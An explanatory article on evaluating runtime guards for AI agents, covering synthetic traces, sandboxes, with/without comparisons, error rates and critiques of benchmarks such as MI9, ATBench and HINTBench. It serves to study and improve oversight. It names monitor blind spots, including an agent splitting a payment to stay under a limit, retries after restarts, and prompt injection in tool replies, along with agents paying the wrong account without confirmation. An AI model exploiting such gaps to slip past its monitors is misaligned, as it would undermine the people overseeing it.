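# Testing runtime governance of AI agents without deploying unsafe agents: synthetic traces, sandboxes and counterfactual comparison

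## What is a runtime guard, and what would show that it works?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by acting on other software. The model produces only text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments (for example, a payment tool with an amount and an account number). The software around the model executes the request and returns the result, then the model reads the result and proposes the next call, until the task ends. A runtime governance layer, or guard, sits inside that loop. It checks the agent's next action before it runs, and can block, change or pause it.

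Developers want to know whether a guard works before they rely on it, but the most direct test would require deploying an unsafe agent. Researchers therefore test guards indirectly, by scoring them on synthetic records of agent behaviour, running agents in isolated environments, and comparing what happens with and without the guard.

### Agents, traces and guards

A trace, which many papers call a trajectory or a transcript, is the ordered record of an agent's actions and of what the environment returned. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation. Much of the harm that guards are meant to prevent is in outcomes, yet a guard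 usually has access only to the trace and the current state. The guide also points out that testing an agent means testing a model together with the software that runs it. A guard becomes part of that software, so a result for one guard applies to the guard, model and other software together, and may not hold for another agent.

A runtime guard differs from ordinary logging because it acts during the run. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (Cruz, 2026) sets three conditions for a runtime layer: it operates while the agent is running, intervenes actively, and takes the history of the run into account. Logs that engineers read afterwards fail the first two. The third is stricter than most of the field requires, since some well-studied guards use only the user's instruction, the present state and the next action. A looser definition, which fits the literature better, is that a guard combines a monitor,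 which assesses whether an action or sequence of actions is unsafe, with some means of intervention.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose an agent that pays suppliers' invoices proposes to transfer €9,000. No money has moved yet. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for robots built on this gap between proposal and execution, in which the agent may propose an action but only the guard can release it.

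For that to hold, the guard has to observe the call before the bank receives it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the agent has no access to the target system. A separate connector holds the credentials and must obtain a current allowance from the guard before making the payment. Qin and colleagues prove that no request can bypass the checks in such an arrangement. The proof takes a few lines because it assumes that only one channel leads to execution. In a real company with old software and several ways into the same account, most of the effort goes into making that assumption true.

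Next the monitor evaluates the call, which it can do alone or together with what came before. The monitor in *RATION* (2026) does both. It compares the tool and its arguments with a written policy, then adds the proposed amount to a running total to check whether the total would pass a limit. A transfer of €9,000 might be acceptable in the morning but break the limit as the sixth such transfer of the day. The monitor then returns one of a few verdicts. *Agentao* (2026) uses allow, prompt (ask for confirmation) and deny; Qin and colleagues use allow, modify, deny and escalate.

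If the verdict is anything other than "allow", the guard intervenes. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), a test suite for agents that operate a desktop computer, uses a simple version of this. The guard withholds the action and returns a brief explanation, and the agent proposes a different action from the same state. The agent gets two retries, and if the guard rejects both, the run ends and counts as a failure.

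Finally, the guard logs the call, the verdict and the result, which makes it possible to check the earlier steps. Qin and colleagues examined 240,000 logged decisions from their simulations and found that no request was executed under their guard without passing both of its checks.

### Kinds of monitor and intervention

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules, such as a ban on payments above a certain sum or on deletions outside a certain folder. They always give the same verdict on the same input, but they cover only the cases someone thought to write down. *LEANGUARD* (2026) takes this approach, with a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

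A state machine is a rule that tracks how far a sequence of actions has progressed and which steps may come next. In *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), for example, a bank transfer puts the machine into a waiting state and counts as a violation unless a manager approves it within 60 seconds.

A model-based classifier is a separate language model that reads the context and the proposed action and returns a label. Such classifiers can handle cases that no rule anticipated, but they flag some safe actions and miss some dangerous ones. The error analysis in *StepGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that can put too much weight on a sensitive-looking tool or a suspicious context without checking whether the user authorised the action. It also missed dangers that arose only from a combination of steps.

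Outcome predictors forecast what an action would lead to and judge the forecast. *SeerGuard* (2026) does this for agents that operate a mobile phone, predicting in words what a tap would change before it happens. However, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving predictions a larger role in the agent's decisions did not steadily improve its safety.

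Interventions vary at least as much. A guard can refuse an action, with or without giving a reason. It can replace the action with a safer one, or take away some of the agent's tools for the rest of the run. It can ask a human, which in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) means suspending the agent until someone with more authority answers. The bluntest option is to end the run.

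A stop-only guard can do no more than end the run. A steering guard lets the agent continue after it intervenes, perhaps with feedback or a replaced action. Neither design guarantees safety. Ending a run halfway can itself do damage; Wang and colleagues mention a trading agent that leaves its positions unhedged. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that a guard that refuses an action and lets the run continue can prevent a wrong action but cannot force a right one. The failures that remain are therefore ones where the agent omits a needed action.

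### The direct test and its substitutes

The most direct test of a runtime guard would cause the harm that the guard is meant to prevent, largely to people who had no say in the experiment. The experimenter would let an unsafe agent act in the world without the guard, then for the same length of time with it, and count the harm in each period. The guarded period could also cause harm, because the guard may fail and the experiment is meant to find those failures. A sent payment or a leaked document cannot be taken back when the study ends. If the agent were only occasionally unsafe, the experimenter would also have to wait a long time for enough bad runs to count.

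Synthetic traces are records of agent runs that a model or program has written or altered. A researcher can request a hundred examples of a rare failure and usually knows which traces are meant to be unsafe. This is an offline test, so the guard judges a finished record and cannot change how the run ends.

A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. It allows a live test, in which the agent runs, the guard intervenes, and testers can watch what the agent does after a refusal. This assumes that the isolation holds, but it failed in several incidents in 2026.

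Counterfactual comparison provides a baseline for judging the guard. If a guarded agent does no harm in a sandbox, the guard may have prevented harm, or the agent might have behaved well without it. Running the same tasks without the guard helps to distinguish these cases, provided that nothing else changes. In *StepGuard*, for example, every run uses the same agent model, tasks, tools and sampling settings, and only the guard differs. A finer-grained version restores a recorded run to an earlier point and changes a single action. Most of these comparisons take place in sandboxes, so a study often uses both methods.

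### Detection, prevention and useful work

Saying that a guard "works" may mean that its monitor detects unsafe actions, that its interventions prevent harm, or that the agent still does its useful work. These claims need different evidence, and a guard can meet one while failing another.

Detection is a matter of two error rates. The miss rate is the share of unsafe actions that the monitor lets pass, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe actions that it flags:

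miss rate = unsafe actions passed ÷ all unsafe actions

false alarm rate = safe actions flagged ÷ all safe actions

The detection rate is one minus the miss rate. Both error rates can also be calculated over whole runs instead of single actions, which can change them a lot. A monitor that flags 1% of safe actions will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of safe runs that are 50 actions long, if the alarms are independent. The denominator also needs checking, since Wang and colleagues report a "false positive rate" that divides by the number of detections rather than the number of safe cases.

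Overall accuracy is a poor stand-in for either rate. In Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's test a guard by the name of DeAction labelled 58% of actions correctly and yet recognised only 21% of the unsafe ones as unsafe. (Even that does not settle its miss rate, because the guard would also block an action that it had wrongly labelled as merely unrelated to the task.)

The same work shows that detection can fail to lead to prevention. Its best guard correctly labelled 79.9% of 324 single actions. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan attached this guard to a running agent on 45 tasks that each contained a tempting unsafe shortcut. Without the guard, the agent finished 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, 28 were safe, 15 were unsafe, and 2 ended because the agent had used up its retries. Three results changed with the guard, as one unsafe run became a safe success, another unsafe run was halted, and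 one run that had been safe without the guard was also halted. Chance variation between runs could account for so few changes.

A guard can also prevent a larger share of unsafe runs than the share of violations it detects. In the simulation by Qin and colleagues, monitoring during execution detected 61.3% of violations, yet only 22.2% of runs continued unsafely, compared with 100% without the guard. One reason may be that a violation missed at one check can still be caught at the next. Because the researchers set the chance of detection as a parameter of the simulation, these figures show what would follow from a given detection rate, not how well a real monitor would detect violations.

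The number of calls a guard stops doesn't measure how much harm it prevents either. In its tests on a customer-service benchmark, *LEANGUARD* stopped 1,702 calls before they ran. When the researchers replayed the unguarded episodes, they found at least 33 forbidden calls that had gone through and changed something. The comparison is rough, because the two counts cover different sets of runs and the larger one pools two versions of the guard.

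Guards vary widely in how much they reduce an agent's useful work. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) reports a comparison on 200 inputs in which a guard cut the attack success rate from 16% to zero but also cut the task completion rate from 60% to 28%. The guard stopped 32 attacks, and the agent completed 64 fewer tasks. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports a milder tradeoff for AgentSpec, a rule-based guard that lowered attack success from 47.7% to 29.4% and task completion from 82.9% to 58.1%.

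Some of this loss comes from how the guard intervenes rather than from the monitor. In *LEANGUARD*, task success was 72.7% without the guard, 68.9% when the guard refused without explanation, and 70.9% when it gave feedback. The drop from 72.7% to 70.9% is small enough to be chance. *ToolSafe* (2026) also reports a noticeable loss of legitimate work when a guard ends the run on detecting an attack, and better results when the agent receives feedback and continues.

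A guard can also introduce new problems. In *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers compared 300 guarded runs of a coding agent with its unguarded behaviour. One of their categories was for runs in which the guard introduced an abnormal behaviour. They found 55 runs in which the agent left undone some harmless work it could have completed.

### The effect of a guard on one task

The with/without comparison has an exact form. For a given task, let Y be 1 if the run ends in harm and 0 if it does not. The effect of the guard on that task is

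Y(with guard) − Y(without guard)

A value of −1 means that the guard prevented a harm, 0 that it made no difference, and +1 that it caused a harm. The same formula measures the guard's effect on useful work if Y records whether the agent finished the task safely.

Each run happens either with the guard or without it, so only one of the two outcomes can be observed. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference and described two ways around it. One is to assume that the thing under study stays the same between trials. For example, someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on is right to be sure that the switch caused it, unless the lamp had already been flickering by itself. The other is to estimate the average effect over many cases instead of the effect in a single case. This is the average outcome with the treatment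 minus the average outcome without it.

A sandbox makes it possible to restore the same files, give an agent the same instruction and run it again, but the agent may still act differently. According to Anthropic's guide, agents' behaviour varies from run to run, and by its calculation an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. If a task ends in harm without the guard and safely with it, the guard may have made the difference, or the second run may have gone better by chance. The usual solution is to repeat the runs and average the results.

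### An invented example

In an invented example, an agent attempts 1,000 tasks without a guard, and 40 of them end in harm. On the same tasks, the guard prevents 30 of those harms but causes 2 in runs that would otherwise have been harmless.

| How the run ends | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Finished safely | 900 | 870 |
| Harm | 40 | 12 |
| Unfinished, no harm | 60 | 118 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

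Harm falls from 40 cases to 12, a drop of 70%. In the formula, the average effect per task is 0.012 − 0.040 = −0.028 on harm and 0.870 − 0.900 = −0.030 on useful work. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad the harms are and how much an unfinished task matters, which the table does not show.

Suppose the developer advertises a detection rate of 95%, which is compatible with the table. The monitor flags 38 of the 40 harmful runs, and the intervention prevents the harm in 30 of those. In the other 8, the flag comes after the damage, or the agent is refused and reaches the same result another way. The 12 harms in the guarded runs are then 2 that the monitor missed, 8 that it detected but the intervention did not prevent, and 2 new ones. A weaker monitor with a detection rate of 75% would give the same table if all 30 of its detections led to prevented harms and the same 2 new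 harms appeared. So neither the detection rate nor the fall in harm can be worked out from the other.

A low false alarm rate can mislead in a similar way. At 5%, the monitor would flag 48 of the 960 harmless runs, and more than half of all its flags would be wrong. The net loss of 30 finished tasks may also hide a larger gross loss. If 10 of the 30 runs that the guard saved from harm went on to finish safely, then the guard prevented 40 other runs from finishing safely.

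The example also states how many harms the guard prevented and how many it caused, which no experiment would show directly. A researcher who ran both conditions would see only 40 harms without the guard and 12 with it. The guard could have prevented 28 harms and caused none, or prevented all 40 and caused 12 new ones. A developer deciding whether to switch the guard on would want to know which.

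## How are synthetic traces made and labelled?

A monitor's miss rate on synthetic traces depends as much on the traces and their labels as on the monitor. If a trace is labelled "unsafe" and the monitor passes it, the test counts a miss, even if the label is wrong. For most synthetic traces, language models write the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' replies, and they often propose the label too.

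### From a risk category to a finished trace

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical process for making synthetic traces, which begins with a taxonomy of the kinds of failure that the set should cover. The taxonomy separately classifies where the risk comes from (8 categories, such as a malicious user or a tampered tool), how the agent fails (14, such as acting without confirmation) and what harm results (10, such as financial loss). *AgentDoG* (2026), from the same laboratory, introduces a family of monitors trained on such traces and explains why these classifications are separate. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, is a source of risk, and unauthorised access is something it can lead to, but older taxonomies list the two as if they were alternatives.

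For each trace, a program draws one category of each kind and a selection of tools. The categories allow 1,120 combinations, more than the 497 unsafe traces in ATBench can cover. The tools are descriptions of software functions, mostly adapted from public interfaces and earlier research collections. ATBench includes 2,084 tools, and its traces use 1,954 of them.

A language model acting as planner writes a blueprint that sets out the user's task, the order of the steps, the point where the risk appears and whether the run should end safely. Further model calls fill it in with the opening request, the tool calls, the data the tools return and the agent's replies. No tool runs. When the agent looks up a bank account, for example, a model invents the account. A model also writes any poisoned tool reply that the blueprint includes.

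In some ATBench traces, the planner writes an early episode that leaves something behind, such as a permission or an identifier, and a later one in which the agent misuses it. A monitor that judges each call by itself has little evidence of the misuse.

A filter then discards faulty traces. Fixed rules check that each tool exists and that its required arguments are present, and a model checks that the events are plausible and fit the label. In *AgentDoG*, about 52% of the generated traces passed. Its filter also rejects an unsafe trace unless the later steps clearly show the agent going wrong. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the unsafe runs that would be hardest to recognise, so the remaining traces are probably easier for a monitor to classify.

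In this design, the planner sets the outcome, and therefore the label, before the trace is generated. Labelling then mostly means checking whether the finished trace matches the plan.

### Writing, simulating and inserting

The simplest way to make an unsafe trace is to have a model write all of it. The model can depict any failure on request, at very little cost. However, it invents both the agent's mistake and the environment's response, so the trace is not checked against an actual environment.

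A researcher can instead run a model as the agent against simulated tools. The agent proposes a call, another model writes the tool's reply, and the agent continues from there. If the agent is free to choose, its mistakes are real, but many runs may contain none, and someone has to label every run afterwards. The ATBench and AgentDoG pipelines also generate the trace step by step, but the plan determines whether the agent falls for the attack, so the failures reflect a language model's idea of how an agent fails.

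Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, insert failures into safe traces. They study harm that happens without an attacker, such as when an agent skips a confirmation and sends private notes to the wrong person. They prepare 30 settings by hand, including banking and travel booking, and have a model generate safe traces in them. A model then proposes places where something could go wrong. The pipeline samples one to three of these places, changes the action, tool call or report at each, and rewrites the whole trace to fit.

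The following invented example returns to the agent that pays suppliers' invoices. The company requires a manager to confirm any new bank account.

| Step | Safe trace | Trace with an inserted failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads an invoice for €4,200, payable to an account ending in 71 | Same |
| 2 | Looks up the supplier, whose account on file ends in 38 | Same |
| 3 | Asks the manager, who confirms the account ending in 38 | Notes that the supplier has changed banks, without asking anyone |
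| 4 | Pays €4,200 to the account ending in 38 | Pays €4,200 to the account ending in 71 |
| 5 | Marks the invoice as paid | Same |

The inserted failure is at step 3, but step 4 must also change, or the agent would note one account and pay the other. A careless insertion leaves contradictions like this, and a monitor could learn to detect them instead of the unsafe behaviour.

Inserting a failure into a safe trace gives the researcher a known location for the failure and a safe version that differs in little else. Annotators can still disagree about the location. In the example, one might mark the unfounded note as the unsafe step and another might mark the payment. *HINTBench* counts a monitor's answer as correct if it falls within three steps of the marked step in either direction. Its traces average 24 steps, so this seven-step window covers almost a third of a typical trace.

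### MI9: an evaluation written by one model family

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published an evaluation that tested MI9, the framework with the 60-second approval rule, on traces written entirely by a model. The evaluation has 1,033 scenarios, of which 671 contain an attack and 362 are benign. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the logs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged them.

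The comparison is with two combinations of existing software, both of which include Open Policy Agent, a program that checks records against written rules. One combines it with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, and the other with LangSmith, a service that records the calls made by language-model applications.

| Measure | MI9 | OpenTelemetry | LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
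| Violations detected | 99.81% | 93.98% | 68.52% |
| Types of violation detected | 94.41% | 84.44% | 60.46% |
| "False positive rate" | 0.0121% | 0.0242% | 0% |
| Violations preceded by a warning | 67.2% | 34.1% | 10.7% |
| Attempted violations blocked | 57.8% | 11.6% | 2.0% |

When the "false positive rate" is calculated as a share of detections, it is what statisticians call a false discovery rate. It can be very low even when a guard disrupts a lot of legitimate work. For example, if 10 of a guard's 1,000 flags are wrong, the rate is 1%, but if the test contained only 20 safe cases, the guard flagged half of them.

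MI9's false positive rate of 0.0121% may rest on a single false alarm. The paper reports detection as an average over scenarios. If it averaged the false positive rate the same way, one false alarm among eight detections in one scenario would give MI9's rate, and one among four would give OpenTelemetry's 0.0242%. The paper does not report in how many of the 362 benign scenarios MI9 raised an alarm, which an operator would want to know.

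Wang and colleagues tried to limit leakage between the generator and the judge by giving them different prompts and withholding the hidden labels from the judge. These precautions do not remove tendencies that the models share. If Gemini tends to describe violations in certain phrases, it may also rely on those phrases to recognise them.

The judging is also a problem because a language model calculated the detection rate by counting both the violations present and those detected. Any violation it overlooked would be missing from both counts and would barely affect the rate. The paper mentions a separate rubric that marks the true violations, but does not explain how this is consistent with the judge never receiving the true labels.

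The format of the traces also favoured MI9, because the generator wrote them as sequences of MI9's own event types, including goal changes and memory use inside the agent. LangSmith received the tool calls but not these internal events, where most violations originated, and the paper attributes LangSmith's low score to this. The comparison therefore mainly shows that software cannot detect violations in events it does not receive. The researchers had also tuned MI9 for the test conditions, while both baselines ran on their default settings. A later workshop version by Wang and colleagues refers to comparisons at equal false positive rates, but its appendix contains none.

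The scenarios do not match MI9's stated purpose very well either. MI9 is meant for risks that develop over a sequence of actions, such as privilege escalation, in which an agent gains permissions it should not have. It excludes harms from training data. Yet 111 scenarios involve data poisoning and only 9 involve privilege escalation.

Even taken at face value, the results show a guard that detects nearly every violation but lets more than four in ten of the attempts succeed. "Blocked" here means only that a log describes a block, since no agent was running and there was no action to execute or stop. The evaluation supports the modest claim that MI9's event format can express many kinds of failure. Wang and colleagues call for validation in live systems and warn against using their scenarios as a benchmark.

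### Wrong labels

Suppose that a monitor detects 95% of unsafe traces and flags 1% of safe ones, and that 5% of the labels in each group are wrong. The test would then report:

detection rate = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 90.3%

false alarm rate = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 5.7%

In each line, the product before the plus sign comes from the correctly labelled traces and the product after it from the mislabelled ones. The measured detection rate drops by about 5 points, but the measured false alarm rate is almost six times the true rate. A low false alarm rate is therefore hard to measure without very accurate labels.

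The calculation assumes that labelling errors are independent of the monitor's errors. If the labeller and the monitor make the same mistakes, wrong labels raise the monitor's score, because a dangerous trace that both accept counts as a correct pass. This is the main reason to use different model families for labelling and monitoring.

*AgentDoG* reduces this risk by using verifiers from four model families. It describes the first release of ATBench, which has 250 safe and 250 unsafe traces. Each candidate trace received a quality score from 1 to 5, and the pipeline discarded those below 3. QwQ, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 then independently labelled each trace as safe or unsafe. All four agreed on 273 traces and split on the other 227, a disagreement that a single judge would not have revealed.

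People checked a fifth of the unanimous cases, about 55, and found no errors, although a sample that small cannot rule out an error rate of a few per cent. Two researchers reviewed each disputed trace, and a third settled any disagreement.

Li and colleagues had five members of their own team audit all 1,000 traces in the larger release, of which 503 were safe and 497 unsafe. The reviewers changed the safe or unsafe label on only 5 traces but made 165 corrections to the more detailed labels. In a separate exercise, three annotators labelled 50 unsafe traces in detail. They matched the final labels 84.7% of the time on the source of the risk, 84.7% on the harm and 67.3% on how the agent failed.

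These figures are weaker evidence for the basic safe/unsafe label than they seem. The auditors could see the existing label, which makes it easier to agree with, and the annotators saw only unsafe traces. Verdicts can also be debatable. In one printed example, a user asks an agent to remove a named person from a support group and unassign his tickets immediately, and the agent does so. The trace is labelled unsafe because the agent acted on an identifier from an earlier task without confirmation, but another reader might think the agent was following a clear instruction.

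*HINTBench* measured disagreement more directly. Three annotators independently accepted or rejected 1,147 candidate traces, and pairs of annotators agreed 80.76% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since they accepted most of the traces. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The result was 0.54, which implies a chance agreement of about 58%. All three annotators agreed on 816 traces, accepting 685 and rejecting 131. The final set uses only traces that all three accepted.

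Requiring unanimity gives cleaner labels but excludes borderline cases, where monitors are most likely to differ. AgentDoG keeps its disputed traces after a ruling, which makes the test harder but the labels less certain. A developer could reasonably want to include both clear and disputed cases and score them separately.

### Giveaways and near-twins

A giveaway is a surface feature that separates unsafe traces from safe ones in the test but not in real use. Suppose 60% of the unsafe traces contain a giveaway, and a monitor detects all of these and half of the rest. Its detection rate in the test is 80%, but it would be 50% without the giveaway.

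In two example traces printed by Li and colleagues, the malicious text in a tool's reply sits in a data field called "_injected_instruction", a name a real attacker would have no reason to use. The name points the monitor to the attack, which the monitor would have to find without that help in real use. It does not reveal the verdict by itself, since one of the two traces is safe (the agent notices the problem and stops).

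A monitor can also learn to flag a particular tool, such as a payment tool, if it appears mostly in unsafe training traces. *AgentDoG* prevents this by building its test traces from a library of 2,292 tools that do not occur in the training data. However, the same pipeline generated the training and test traces, so a monitor could still learn to recognise the pipeline's phrasing.

Li and colleagues checked for this kind of overfitting by training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,000 additional traces from their pipeline and testing it on R-Judge, an older benchmark built from records of real agent interactions. The model's accuracy rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. R-Judge does not contain the pipeline's quirks, so they cannot explain this gain, but they could still inflate scores on ATBench.

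In ATBench, a model had no obvious advantage in judging traces from its own family. Qwen3-235B generated the traces, but a version of the same model labelled only 59.2% of them correctly, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.4. People had audited the ATBench labels, whereas MI9 measured success by a Gemini model's judgement.

Some artificial features do not affect the score in this way. Users simulated by a model tend to put all the background into one long request, where a real person might send several short ones. If safe and unsafe traces both have this feature, it does not help a monitor tell them apart, but it makes the test less like real use.

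A test without safe traces that closely resemble the unsafe ones can be as misleading as a test whose traces give away their labels. If every unsafe trace contained a bank transfer and every safe trace were a question about the weather, a monitor that flags all transfers would get a perfect score. If the safe traces were legitimate transfers instead, its false alarm rate would be 100%. In the invoice example, the monitor can tell the two versions apart only by connecting the payment with the missing confirmation.

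Li and colleagues build safe and unsafe variants from the same scenario. In the safe variant, either the risk is absent or the agent handles it properly. The second kind tests a monitor better because the attack text can appear in both variants, so the monitor has to assess how the agent responded to it rather than just detect the text. HINTBench also derives its unsafe traces from safe ones, but its synthetic part has 400 unsafe traces and 136 safe ones, so most of the unsafe traces have no safe counterpart of their own in the final set.

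### How existing monitors score

ATBench and HINTBench both tested general language models alongside specialised monitors. The rates below are calculated from their published scores. The rates for ShieldAgent and Llama Guard 4 on ATBench are approximate because the published figures there are not fully consistent. AgentDoG appears in two sizes, with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

| Monitor | Test set | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
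|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | ATBench | 13% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | ATBench | 29% | 18% |
| AgentDoG (4B) | ATBench | 11% | 61% |
| ShieldAgent | ATBench | 19% | 57% |
| Llama Guard 4 | ATBench | 69% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | HINTBench | 13% | 24% |
| AgentDoG (7B) | HINTBench | 4% | 93% |
| ShieldAgent | HINTBench | 20% | 74% |
| Llama Guard 3 | HINTBench | 90% | 9% |

None of these would be well suited to blocking actions. The specialised monitors with low miss rates also flag most of the safe traces, and the Llama Guard models miss most of the unsafe ones.

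The headline scores partly hide this. Li and colleagues rank monitors by F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

By this measure, AgentDoG scores highest of the specialised monitors on ATBench, at 71.1%, followed by ShieldAgent at 67.7%. But a monitor that flagged every trace would score 66.4%, because half the traces are unsafe. On HINTBench, AgentDoG is the most accurate specialised monitor, at 73.3%, but flagging every trace would be slightly more accurate, at 74.6%.

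Some of these monitors were designed for a different task. Llama Guard's standard instructions call for a verdict on the last message only, so a bad transfer halfway through a trace is outside their scope. HINTBench also used each specialised monitor with its own standard instructions, and tested it on failures without an attacker, which many of the monitors were not designed to detect. The results show how well these monitors work on a new task, and adapting them might improve the scores. People trained on the HINTBench guidelines labelled 93.1% of the traces correctly, compared with 84.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model, so the task is feasible.

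These scores also come from letting the monitor read each trace to the end, which a runtime guard cannot do. *HINTBench* includes a second test that cuts each unsafe trace off just after the first risky action and adds an equal number of shortened safe traces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed about 60% of the unsafe traces in this test, up from 13% on the full traces, while its false alarm rate fell from 24% to about 7%. One likely reason is that the consequences that reveal a failure often appear in the later steps, which the shortened traces leave out.

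## When does a score on recorded traces match a live run?

Until a guard that can only end runs acts, the agent reads the same instructions, receives the same tool replies and chooses its actions in the same way as it would without the guard. A recording of an unguarded run therefore contains the guarded run, which ends where the guard would have stopped it. If this argument holds, researchers can score such a guard from logs without running the agent again.

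### Cutting a recorded run short

At each step, the tester shows the monitor only the history so far and the next proposed action. If the monitor first flags step k, the guarded run consists of steps 1 to k − 1, and any harm in those steps is the harm that happens despite the guard. If the monitor flags nothing, the guarded run is the whole recording.

Suppose an agent sends €9,000 to a fraudster at step 4 of a five-step run. Only a flag at step 4 or earlier would prevent the payment, but a test on the finished trace would also count a flag at step 5 as a detection.

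This procedure avoids Holland's problem that only one of the two outcomes of a run can be observed. The full recording gives the outcome without the guard and the shortened recording gives the outcome with it, so chance variation between runs doesn't affect the comparison. This also means that an agent with a stop-only guard can never finish a task that the unguarded agent failed to finish.

To match a live run, a score has to account for when the guard intervenes. *DreamGuard* (2026) measures how often a guard intervenes before the first hazardous action, and reports 96.3% for its own guard on a test set called SafetyDrift. A score also has to account for false alarms, which add up over the steps of a run. *MobileGrail* (2026), which describes a guard for phone agents, counts a harmless run as a false alarm if the guard blocks it even once. This is the right count for a guard that ends the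 run at its first flag. *HINTBench*'s test on shortened traces comes close to the full procedure but collects only one verdict per trace, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a full online experiment.

### Where the shortened run is wrong

The argument makes three assumptions that can each fail in an ordinary office: the agent has no information about the guard, nobody restarts the run after a stop, and stopping halfway does no harm itself.

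Suppose the agent's instructions mention that a monitor ends any run with a single payment above €5,000. In older logs, recorded without that instruction, the agent pays €9,000 in one transfer, which the monitor flags. An agent that has read about the limit might send two transfers of €4,500 instead, and the monitor would allow both. A test on the logs would count the €9,000 payment as prevented, even though the monitor would not stop it in a live run.

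Restarts cause a different error. Suppose a scheduler restarts any invoice run that ends early, up to two times, and the monitor catches a bad payment 90% of the time. The miss rate measured on the logs would be 10%. But if the agent tries the same payment after every restart and the monitor's misses are independent, the chance of the payment eventually going through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

Stopping a run can itself cause harm. For example, an agent might update a supplier's bank details by deleting the old record and then adding the new one. If the guard ends the run between the two steps, the company has no account on file and the next legitimate payment fails. The recording doesn't show this failure because the unguarded agent went on to add the new record.

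For the scores to match, the monitor must also receive the same information in the test as it would in a live run. A monitor that looks up an account balance before each decision will get today's balance when it evaluates last month's run, unless someone stored the old balance.

### Why steering guards need more than a log

The argument does not hold for a steering guard, because the agent continues after the intervention. If the agent is told that a payment was refused because nobody had confirmed the account, it might ask the manager, pay the account on file, give up, or try another payment tool. The unguarded log does not contain the refusal, so it does not show how the agent would respond.

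The log still limits the possible answers, but the range can be very wide. In the earlier invented example, the monitor flagged 38 of the 40 harmful runs and 48 of the 960 harmless ones. Suppose all 38 flags on harmful runs come before the harm. Under the assumptions above, a stop-only guard would leave 2 harmful runs. A steering guard would intervene in all 86 flagged runs, and the log does not show how those runs would then end. The total number of harmful runs could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 88, compared with 40 without a guard.

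The agent's next action depends partly on what the guard tells it. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studied this for household robots in a simulator. Its guard looks at an image and a proposed action, such as watering a plant that stands above a power strip, then names the type of risk and describes the hazard. At steps known to be risky, the researchers gave such outputs from several guards to the models that plan the robot's actions, then checked whether the planner's next action matched a precaution that people had chosen.

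| What the guard got right | Planner chose the matching precaution |
|---|---|
| Risk type and hazard | 90.4% |
| Hazard only | 78.5% |
| Risk type only | 58.6% |
| Neither | 28.4% |

A test that records only "safe" or "unsafe" would miss these differences. In one example, a guard described a kettle on a wet sink as a slipping risk, and the planner took a generic precaution that did nothing about the electrical danger. But the drop from 90.4% to 28.4% probably overstates the effect of the explanation, because when a scene is simple, the guard is more likely to explain it correctly and the planner is more likely to handle it well whatever explanation it receives.

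Choi and colleagues also scored guards at every step of prepared safe runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 88% of the risky steps, but only 22% of its flags were correct. Because the runs were fixed in advance, a false alarm at one step had no effect on the next. In a live run, the robot might respond to each false alarm by moving something or abandoning the task, so the later steps would differ from those in the test.

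### Reweighting logged runs

Off-policy evaluation is a statistical method for estimating how one policy would perform from records of another. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. Here, the logs come from the old policy (the agent alone), and the aim is to estimate the results of a new policy (the agent with the guard).

The idea is to count a logged run more heavily if the new policy would produce it more often. The weight of a run with T steps is a product of ratios:

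weight = [p_new(a₁ | h₁) ÷ p_old(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [p_new(a_T | h_T) ÷ p_old(a_T | h_T)]

In this formula, a_t is the action at step t and h_t is the history before it. The probabilities of the environment's replies are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The estimated harm rate is the average of weight × Y over the logged runs, where Y is again 1 for harm and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the only choice that matters is whether the agent pays at once or asks the manager first. The agent alone pays at once in 80% of runs and asks in 20%, while the guarded agent would pay at once in 40% and ask in 60%. The weights are therefore 0.5 for runs with immediate payments and 3 for runs in which the agent asks. If 10% of immediate payments and 1% of confirmed payments end in harm, the harm rate in the logs is 8.2%. The reweighted estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 10% + 0.2 × 3 × 1% = 4.6%, which equals the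 rate the guarded agent would produce.

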